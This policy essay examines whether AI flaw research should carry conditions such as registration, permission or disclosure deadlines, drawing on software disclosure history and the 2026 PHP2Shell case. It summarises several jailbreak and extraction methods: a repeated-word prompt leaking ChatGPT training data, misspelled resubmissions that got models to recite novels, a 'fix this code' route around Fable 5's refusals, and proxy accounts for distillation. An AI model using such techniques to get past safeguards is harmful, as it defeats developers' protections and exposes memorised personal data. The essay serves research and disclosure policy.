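# Prior Notification and Coordinated Disclosure as Conditions on AI Flaw Research

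## What counts as AI flaw research, and why might a law attach conditions to it?

AI flaw research is the testing of AI systems for unsafe, insecure or otherwise unwanted behavior, usually by people outside the company that built them. Much of it breaks that company's terms of service, and some of it resembles an attempt to copy the product. Lawmakers and companies that want to protect the research may therefore attach conditions, such as requiring testers to register first or to report what they find before they publish. These conditions may keep people who want to copy a model from posing as researchers, but they may also let a developer decide who studies its product.

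A safety tester and someone collecting training data for his own model can look the same to the developer of a commercial language model. The tester wants to know how often the model's safeguards fail, so she sends it a list of forbidden requests in many phrasings and counts the answers that should have been refusals. Both people write a short program that reads questions from a file, sends them through the developer's API (the interface by which other programs use the model) and saves the replies. In its logs, the developer sees two accounts, each sending several thousand similar prompts at machine speed. It cannot see what each person later does with the saved replies, which is how the two differ.

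On a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on machine learning, said he uses almost the same script to evaluate models and to collect training data from them, and asked how a company could tell which he was doing. (He takes his training data from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.) Nathan Lambert, the host, thought a company could tell mostly from the quantity of queries, plus repetitive patterns across similar accounts. Another guest, known as Swyx, agreed that somebody sending hundreds of thousands of queries is probably not just running a benchmark, but found smaller volumes hard to classify because some benchmarks require asking the same questions three to five times.

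Anthropic, whose complaint had prompted that conversation, takes much the same view as Lambert. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless alone and suggests an attack only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested judging queries in batches instead of one at a time. They converted each query into a numerical representation of its meaning, grouped queries into batches of 1,500, and measured how much each batch differed from past ordinary traffic. Their detector caught every batch made up entirely of queries meant to copy the model, and raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of ordinary batches. When only 5 percent of the queries in a batch were copying queries,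 it caught 59 percent of such batches.

Those results help the developer more than the safety tester. The ordinary traffic in the experiment came from chat logs and standard language tasks, such as film reviews and reading comprehension, and included no safety testing. A detector that flags any departure from ordinary use would presumably also flag several thousand attempts at forbidden requests. Copyists can also adapt. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that methods based on query patterns may falter against attackers who imitate benign use.

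### Flaws, copies and weights

A flaw is any condition of an AI system that leads to unsafe, insecure or otherwise unwanted behavior. The term is broader than "vulnerability" in ordinary software security, which means a defect that lets an attacker into a system or its data. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has a flaw even if nobody has broken into anything. This broad definition follows *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the US Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith security research, which covers access solely to test for or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used primarily to promote safety. It then extends that definition to eliciting any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. In one of the paper's cases, an artist found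 that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account. A definition limited to security would have excluded the artist, since few people would call plagiarism a security flaw.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safety testers routinely use jailbreaks, and so do some people trying to copy a model. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, recalls OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had jailbroken OpenAI's API to obtain reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before it answers and that OpenAI hides by default. A rule against probing a model's reasoning can also affect researchers. In September 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to users who tried to expose the reasoning of its new o1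 models. One went to Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla's programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws in generative AI. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* reported that he had meant his jailbreaks as research. In the warning, which eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) reproduced, OpenAI told recipients to stop and said they might lose access to the model after further violations. Some users said they received the warning merely for asking about the model's "reasoning".

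Model extraction means querying a model to learn its parameters or capabilities in order to reproduce them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The two overlap, but much distillation is routine and permitted. Developers distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and many smaller groups distill other people's models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of the Olmo models, which Lambert helped to build and which draw on a mix of open and closed models. It adds that developers generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing products but have largely not enforced the ban. Lambert would call the disputed conduct jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington is inconsistent because it defends American companies' training on copyrighted text as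 fair use while it condemns Chinese training on American outputs as an attack.

Weight exfiltration, by contrast, means taking the file that stores a model's learned parameters, or weights, from the systems that hold it. Querying a model, however often, does not give the user this file. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) bases much of the case against the phrase "model theft" on this point, since the model remains a black box to the person distilling it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted parts of production language models through queries alone, but those parts are not the whole file. A copyist normally ends up with a second model that imitates the first, after a great many queries and a separate training run.

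For this reason an exemption for outside testing and an exemption for handling weights raise different risks. The worst outcome of the first is that somebody poses as a researcher and leaves with a large collection of outputs. The developer can watch the collection grow and, unless the exemption forbids it, slow it down or cut it off. The worst outcome of the second is a complete working copy, which its holder can run unmonitored, strip of its safeguards and duplicate, and which no account suspension will reach. A duty to get permission first looks heavy-handed for querying and hard to avoid for weights that a developer keeps private. (With models such as Meta's Llama 2 the developer has already published the weights, and Longpre and colleagues note that researchers like to test them partly because nobody can close their account for it.)

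The deeper access that would most help a careful tester would also help someone trying to copy the model. Longpre and colleagues say that rigorous testing often needs more than the text of the model's replies. It may need the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, its internal representations, or the version that existed before safety training. Sokhansanj names word-by-word probabilities and full reasoning chains as the sort of output that would make a developer's complaint about distillation much stronger if distillers could get it.

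### The rules a tester may break

The most immediate rules are in the developer's own terms of service, the contract that a user accepts when opening an account. These terms incorporate a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others in 2024 and found that they prohibited many standard test methods, including jailbreaks. They also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company can warn a user, throttle an account or terminate it on suspicion of a violation alone.

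The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, allows both lawsuits and prosecutions over access to a computer "without authorization" or in excess of it. For years researchers feared that any breach of a website's terms might qualify. The Supreme Court removed much of that fear in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police sergeant who, for money, searched a database he was entitled to use. The Court disregarded his motive and asked whether he had entered a part of the system that was closed to him. Sokhansanj explains that an ordinary breach of terms therefore does not generally violate the Act, but that using false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies to get around a cut-off might. A researcher whose account the developer has suspended could thus violate the Act as well as the developer's terms by opening a second account under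 another name to finish the study.

Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans the circumvention of technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Whether talking a model out of a refusal counts as circumvention is far from clear. Longpre and colleagues treat the section as a real risk anyway, because it had already hampered security researchers enough for them to seek an exemption. (It has research exceptions, with conditions of their own.)

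Trade secret law protects valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It generally allows reverse engineering. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who has lawfully obtained a product may take it apart to learn how it works. Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary outputs are weak candidates for protection because anyone with an account can get them. The best counterargument is that a distiller with a network of proxy accounts learns more than any normal customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a claim over mass scraping of insurance quotes go forward, but that dispute also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Model weights have a stronger claim to protection because developers guard them closely, and a person who breaks in and copies them would be among the clearest targets for a trade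 secret suit.

A tester with one honest account is therefore more likely to lose the account than to lose a lawsuit. The same body of law is also fairly lenient toward a distiller who uses one honest account, which helps explain the pressure for new prohibitions such as H.R. 8283, a bill before Congress. A prohibition broad enough to cover that distiller could also cover the tester, which is why there is interest in research exemptions and safe harbors. A research exemption is a rule of law that excuses research from a prohibition. A safe harbor is a promise or rule that people who meet stated conditions will not face lawsuits, prosecution or loss of access.

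### Five conditions

The conditions a legislature or company might attach to AI flaw research differ in what they require of the researcher and, more importantly, in whether anyone can refuse.

| Condition | Who must act, and when | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before testing | The researcher gives a name and a plan to the developer or a public body before the first query | Nobody, if testing may begin once the notice is in |
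| Permission before testing | The researcher applies, and the developer or its delegate answers, before the first query | The developer or its delegate, by refusing or by not replying |
| Report after a finding | The researcher sends the details to the developer soon after finding a flaw | Nobody can stop the test, but whoever judges compliance can deny protection afterwards |
| Wait before publication | The researcher keeps the details private from the report until a set date | Nobody, if the date is fixed; the developer, if publication needs its consent |
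| Compulsory central channel | The researcher reports to a designated third party, which passes the report to everyone affected | The third party, if it may reject reports or hold them back |

Registration and reporting are notice conditions because the researcher must tell someone but doesn't need anyone's agreement. Permission is an authorization condition, which does require agreement. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, users who meet the eligibility criteria can apply to work with adjusted safeguards. Coordinated disclosure combines a report with a wait. The finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes later. The disclosure deadline is the date after which the finder may publish whether or not a fix exists; Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period. The third party in the last row is a coordinator.

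Timing affects what a condition can achieve. Registration puts a stated purpose on record before the queries begin, whereas a duty to report findings applies only to people who find something. Neither a tester whose attacks all fail nor someone who copies a model without looking for flaws would have anything to report.

The conditions in the right-hand column can still give the developer a veto, meaning the power to stop, delay or narrow research or its publication, whether by refusing or by not replying. Registration turns into permission if the researcher must wait for an acknowledgment and the developer is slow to send one. This is a realistic worry because the researcher access programs that Longpre and colleagues examined often did not tell applicants that they had been unsuccessful. A reporting duty can give the developer similar power after the study is done. In 2024 both Meta and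 Anthropic offered safe harbors for security research in which the company kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

### Shelter for copying, or research by leave

If a statute banned model extraction but exempted research unconditionally, a person collecting training data could run a genuine safety benchmark, publish the failure rate, truthfully claim to be a researcher and keep the outputs. To overcome the exemption, the developer would have to prove what became of the data later, possibly on computers in another country. If the exemption also barred account suspensions, the developer would lose its quickest remedy as well. Anthropic lists security research programs, along with educational accounts and startup organizations, among the routes that people most commonly exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, and says that it has tightened verification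 for them. Fraud through these programs supports attaching some conditions to the exemption, but it also suggests that a determined copyist can pass a check on entry.

Suppose the same statute protected only researchers who had the developer's permission. The developer, which has the most to lose from an embarrassing result, would learn of the study before it began and could block it without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar situation under the voluntary arrangements of 2024, where well-meaning researchers either waited on unresponsive access programs or broke the rules and risked losing their accounts. They also report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI improved their chances of admission to its programs. Such an exemption would give independent critics little that they lacked before and might leave them worse off, because testing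 without permission would fall under a new prohibition.

Also, conditions on an exemption can deter only copyists who want legal cover, most plausibly companies with assets or staff within reach of an American court. Copyists who work through false names and proxy accounts never planned to rely on the exemption, so they can ignore its conditions, while every honest researcher has to comply.

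## How do disclosure deadlines work in software security?

A wait before publication has the longest record of the conditions that a law might attach to AI flaw research, because people who find software vulnerabilities have argued about it for decades. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. Users learn what they are exposed to, and the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) comes under public pressure to write a patch. Under non-disclosure, the finder tells only the vendor, or nobody, so attackers can't learn about the flaw from a publication. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, but this leaves open who decides how long the finder waits.

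Much of the argument took place on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993 where researchers posted full details of vulnerabilities. Scott Culp, who then ran Microsoft's security response center, complained in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that such postings had helped the people who wrote that year's computer worms. But withholding details did not reliably stop people from building attack tools. In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found a vulnerability in the programming language PHP and considered his exploit, the working attack code, too dangerous to release. According to *php2shell* (2026), a history of the problem by the security firm Calif, two companies that sold exploits eventually built their own.

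In a 2000 message to Bugtraq, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University with US government funding, announced that it would publish the vulnerabilities it received 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It would still not publish exploits, Government Technology reported at the time. A deadline gives people who find vulnerabilities a reason to wait before publishing them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that it does not stay quiet until a patch exists because finders who see nothing happen often feel that they have no choice but to publish to force the vendor to act.

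Google also tried letting vendors set the disclosure date. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding vulnerabilities in its own and other companies' products, says Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

### Who sets the date

CERT/CC still uses the 45-day period. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor gains no time by failing to answer. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It tells vendors about its plans, negotiates other dates when required and posts statements from vendors that disagree with its assessment, but it makes the final decision. It can also decline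 a case, for example because the vulnerability is minor or its staff are busy, and it then advises the finder to approach the vendor directly.

Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability. If a vendor ships a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, so that users can install the update. If the vendor commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline, Project Zero may wait for it, but still publishes the details by day 120. If a vendor declines to fix the problem, the team publishes its report without waiting. For vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days. By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in the design of computer processors.

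In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing vulnerability reports before publishing their contents (Willis 2025). Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, without technical details. The main purpose is to alert companies that build on another company's component. A chip maker may have a patch ready months before phone makers include it in their own updates, and phone makers can ask for it sooner if they know it is coming. Willis, writing for the team, concedes that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no such customers. Project Zero's public list for 2026 shows the trial and the 90-day deadline both still in use in November.

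Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the process. Under ISO/IEC 29147:2018, vendors should give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, communicate with those who do, and publish advisories that tell users about the problem and the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers the work inside the company, from confirming the report and judging its severity to developing, testing and releasing the fix. Neither standard sets a number of days for a patch. Finders and coordinators set the fixed deadlines.

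A vendor can therefore ask CERT/CC or Project Zero for more time, but it cannot extend the deadline alone. If it does nothing, the details come out, whereas its silence would amount to a veto if publication needed its consent. (CERT/CC and Project Zero set their dates by custom. No statute obliges a vendor to meet them.)

### From report to patch: PHP in 2026

PHP runs roughly 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language the survey firm W3Techs can identify. In October 2026 its developers released patches for two vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, either of which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

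According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing a problem from an outside audit in 2024 noticed another. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody had a working attack. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking older programs, opening a new way to crash servers or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a structural failure.

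On August 11, 2026, Calif reported a way to turn the memory problem into a full attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another method of attack on August 24. The fix became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends. Before the release, the project shared the patch in confidence with distributors, the organizations that package PHP for users.

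The vulnerabilities stayed secret for ten weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported that on October 20 someone posted their official identification numbers on the forum Hacker News and said that they allowed server takeover. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes two further breaches of secrecy. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. Then, early on October 21, Chainguard, one of the distributors, released software containing the fix while everyone else was still waiting, so attackers could study the fix to work out the vulnerability. The project published its patches later that day, one day ahead of plan according to Greig.

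It is unclear whether any attacker had found the vulnerabilities before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited reports of exploitation to justify the early release, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not hold up. Attacks became common soon after the patches came out, and many servers could not install the patches. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive a fix.

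The patch came 71 days after Calif's report. That is within the 90 days that Project Zero would have allowed and well past CERT/CC's 45, although CERT/CC might have granted more time for a change this deep in the software. The project had not settled on a fix in the previous two years, but it finished one within ten weeks of outsiders reporting the vulnerability. Outside pressure probably helped, but the reports also contained a working attack, which would have made the fix a higher priority even without a deadline.

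The leak supports another of Project Zero's rules. By default, the team refuses to share its reports with third parties, even affected ones, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. That rule is hard to follow for software as widely used as PHP, because distributors need the patch early to get it to their users on the day of publication, yet each distributor could release it too soon. The case reminded Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, of earlier disclosures involving many parties, beginning with the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's domain name system.

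### Why a threatened date moves the patch

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, use an economic model to explain why a vendor that sets its own patch date tends to be late. A faster patch costs more because the vendor must pull engineers off other work and test in a hurry, but each day of delay exposes users to attack. The vendor pays the whole cost of speed but bears only part of the users' losses, perhaps through lost sales or a damaged reputation, so it waits longer than would be best for everyone together.

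In the model, a public body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep the vulnerability secret, and the vendor then chooses when to patch it. Publication before the patch raises users' losses sharply because many more attackers know what to try. The vendor bears some of those extra losses and can avoid them by patching on time, so a credible threat to publish may bring the patch forward without being carried out.

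Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a patch in 60 days costs $60,000 and a patch in 120 days costs $30,000. Until the patch is ready, users lose $1,000 a day while the vulnerability is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| Publication date | Day the vendor patches | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
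|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 60 | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 30 | 38 | $95,000 | $110,000 | $205,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor patches on day 120, when waiting another day would save it about $250 in development costs but also cost it $250, its quarter of the users' daily losses. With a deadline at day 60, waiting an extra day would save the vendor about $1,000 and cost it $2,500, so it patches on time, which is the best result available. A deadline at day 30 is so tight that the vendor prefers to miss it by eight days. Users suffer the higher losses during those days, and the overall result is worse than with no deadline.

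The example optimistically assumes that users are safe as soon as the patch exists. Arora, Telang and Xu relax this assumption by letting the share of users who install a patch depend on its quality. They find that a longer secret period does not always produce a better patch.

### What the fix times show

The best-known test of the theory is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and estimated the chance that a vendor would patch a still-unpatched vulnerability at any given moment. Public disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. As a hypothetical example, if the chance rose from 1 percent to 2.5 percent a day, the median wait would fall from about 69 days to about 27. They also found that open-source vendors patched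 faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster.

Project Zero's later figures concern the threat of disclosure rather than disclosure itself. Between February 2015 and July 2025, the team had 1,927 reports that were new or fixed. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the next 14 days. The other 60 became public without a patch. One vendor responded 40 percent faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

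Google Project Zero's list for 2026 shows that by November 3 vendors had closed 57 of the year's reports, with a median time of 42 days. Only three took longer than 90 days, and the slowest took 101. Six more reports had passed the deadline with no fix, and the oldest two dated from March 17. Five of the six concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products, so Google apparently finds its own researchers' deadlines as hard to meet as other vendors do.

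These figures fit the theory, but they don't show how much of the speed comes from the deadline. Vulnerabilities in the 2010 study were not disclosed at random. Those that became public early may have been easier to find or already under attack, and vendors might have patched them quickly anyway. Project Zero has no comparison group of similar reports without a deadline, and a vendor that got faster over seven years may have hired more people. Project Zero also says that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement could come from delaying other finders' reports. That part would disappear if every finder set a deadline.

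Patching quickly is also only a proxy for reducing harm to users. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched vulnerabilities makes little short-term difference to attackers, because its reports usually describe one part of a longer attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably find another way in. This is plausible for the complicated products the team studies, but less convincing for a vulnerability like those in PHP, where a single request could be enough. The argument also comes from the team whose policy is in question.

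### The strain of 2026

Deadlines assume that a vendor can deal with reports about as fast as they arrive. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, and PHP's security team now receives far more of them. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the small team of volunteers and paid developers published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability, but still had a backlog. Ruling out a false report generated by a model takes as long as confirming a real one. Projects that depend on GitHub, the code-hosting service, to issue identification numbers for their vulnerabilities can face a second wait, because some of GitHub's reviews now take weeks.

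Project Zero is also reporting more flaws. Its 2026 list contains 36 reports from the first six months and 71 from the next four. On August 25 alone, the team sent Apple 14 reports about image-decoding software, and ten of them were still open in early November. At that point, 44 reports across all vendors were unfixed but still within their deadlines, including 33 sent to Apple. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from AI, but vendors have the same 90 days to fix each flaw no matter how many reports they receive.

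AI also helps the teams that receive vulnerability reports. PHP's team uses a restricted OpenAI system, Daybreak Red, to check whether claimed attacks work and to group reports that share a root cause. People still make each decision and write or review each patch, so AI helps more with sorting reports than with the slow work of fixing flaws. For PHP, the hardest part had been agreeing on which fix to ship.

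A backlog may justify longer deadlines, but AI can also help attackers find vulnerabilities, which may justify shorter ones because secrecy protects users less when others are likely to discover the flaw. In the invented example above, if overwork made fast patches four times as expensive, the best date would move from day 60 to day 120. If users' losses during the secret period were four times as high instead, the best date would move to day 38, the earliest the vendor would still meet. With both changes, it would be day 76, because the overworked vendor would miss any earlier date.

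Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause in PHP on the same day, after it had gone unfixed for two years. An attacker with similar tools could have found it that week too. Project Zero has long justified its deadline partly by such overlaps, since a vendor can safely delay a fix only if nobody else knows about the flaw. Project Zero also claims that publication does little harm, which assumes that turning a report into a working attack takes considerable skill and effort. Tools like Daybreak Red, which OpenAI limits to approved defenders, are built partly to test whether an attack works. As attackers gain similar abilities, missed deadlines will probably become more dangerous for users, even as overworked maintainers miss more of them.

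## Do software deadlines fit flaws in AI models?

A disclosure deadline assumes that the vendor can write a patch, check that it works and get it to users in time. PHP's developers needed two years and a push from outside to produce a patch. An AI developer may never have one, because no particular line of code produces the bad behavior. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, considers AI models' vulnerabilities harder to identify precisely than ordinary bugs because models learn their behavior from data, though it considers them sometimes easy to exploit.

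The table compares a software bug with three flaws in AI models: a jailbreak, a biased output (such as a shortlist with fewer women than equally qualified men), and memorized training data, which is text from the training set that a model can reproduce word for word.

| Flaw | Does a fix exist? | Can a tester verify it? | Are other developers' models affected? | Can the developer update released copies? |
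|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Usually | Yes, by rerunning the attack and reading the new code | Only if they share code or a design | Yes, once users install the patch |
| Jailbreak | For the reported prompt, usually; for every variant, no | Only as a failure rate | Often | Hosted models yes, downloaded weights no |
| Biased output | In part, through further training | Only as a rate, and people must agree on the measure | Probably, where training data overlap | Hosted models yes, downloaded weights no |
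| Memorized training data | Filters can block the output; removing the data may mean retraining | Only for the prompts tried | Memorization is general, but the text varies | Hosted models yes, downloaded weights no |

Verification is hard because a model's answers vary between attempts, so a tester can only estimate how often it fails. If a model refuses a forbidden request 1,000 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Small biases take more answers to detect. If a model shortlists about half of all applicants, a tester would need roughly 10,000 answers about men and 10,000 about women to detect a gap of two percentage points between their shortlisting rates. Traffic like that also makes a developer suspect the tester of copying the model.

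A disclosure date is harder to set when a flaw affects several developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that AI failures may transfer between models and that several parties may have to deal with them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, treats jailbreaks that work on nearly any request as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs. Publishing as soon as one developer has a filter leaves the other developers' models exposed, but waiting for the slowest developer in effect lets that developer set the date.

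Whether a fix reaches users depends mainly on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted model, the developer changes the filter once and every user gets the change, so the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches are unnecessary. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies that people have already downloaded or the variants they have trained from them. Old PHP servers pose a similar problem, but their owners have a reason to upgrade because they are the likely victims of an attack, while someone who uses a jailbreak to get forbidden answers has a reason to keep the old copy. Delaying disclosure of a flaw in an open-weight model can therefore help the developer improve the next release, but it cannot protect anyone from the version already released.

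### Two 90-day waits

On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt made it repeat the word "poem". His team did not discover until July 31 that the strange output contained long passages from a public collection of training text. The team sent OpenAI a draft paper on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. These dates come from *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the team's own summary.

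In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than ten thousand of ChatGPT's training examples for about $200 in queries. When told to repeat a word forever, ChatGPT would eventually produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. One answer included a real email address and phone number. They found no other commercial model on which the attack worked, but they shared their findings with the makers of the open models in the study as well as with OpenAI. Before they contacted OpenAI, other researchers had come across the same trick in early August, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter, though these researchers did not realize that the text was training data.

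OpenAI did respond, and ChatGPT refused the prompt when journalists tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But Nasr's team distinguished the exploit, the repeated word, from the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorized training data and could be made to reproduce it. A filter for repeated words removes only the exploit. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples, so the repeated word was not the only exploit.

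*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case involving four developers. In August 2025, the researchers found that they could get commercial models to recite copyrighted novels. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue verbatim, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers resubmitted the instruction with random misspellings and odd capitals until one version worked. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, that took 258 attempts with Claude, which then produced 95.8 percent of the book nearly word for word. It took 5,179 attempts with GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less.

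The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. On November 29 they noticed that Claude's app no longer offered the 3.7 Sonnet models, though they do not say that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, and they published in January 2026. Publishing without a fix probably did little harm, since anyone can buy the books, and the researchers released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright. Publishing would have been harder to justify if the models had reproduced medical records.

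### Waiting when there is no fix

The threat of publication can speed up a patch only if a patch is possible. If the developer cannot remove the flaw, delaying publication just leaves users uninformed, and others may find the flaw in the meantime.

Software deadlines largely do not fit jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines.

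Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree with Google in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. The two argue that companies can usually fix a known jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. This is compatible with Vassilev's proof that some prompt will always get through, because the reported prompt may still be blockable. Even before it has a filter, a developer with private notice can also watch for accounts that try the technique.

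Anthropic's experience with its Claude Fable 5 model supports both sides. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's refusal to look for security flaws. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, in which Moussouris describes reading their paper, they asked the model to "fix this code" and then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix this without making the model worse for defenders. But 18 days after US export controls forced the model offline over the Amazon report, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging requests, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

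A 99 percent block rate is less protective than it sounds against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 258 attempts, the number that Claude 3.7 Sonnet withstood in the book study, would be more than 90 percent. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice hundreds of near-identical requests. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable 5, so blocking that demonstration in one product probably denied attackers little.

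New jailbreaks can also appear quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. But by January, testers had spent 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defenses without finding such a jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones.

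A disclosure deadline doesn't help if nobody reads the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36 percent of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reports. The threat of publication is also weak for a chemical weapon jailbreak, because a responsible finder would not publish the prompt even after 90 days. The finder could still publish that the jailbreak exists and when the developer learned of it, much as Project Zero now does soon after it reports a vulnerability.

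Notifying developers is therefore useful even when a flaw can't be fully fixed, but a long wait before disclosure is harder to justify. Judging by Anthropic's response, a filter for one technique may take a few weeks, although Anthropic was working under unusual pressure. A 90-day wait makes more sense if the developer is using the time to retrain or withdraw the model. In the book study, some systems were still vulnerable after a wait several weeks longer than a filter should take.

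### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

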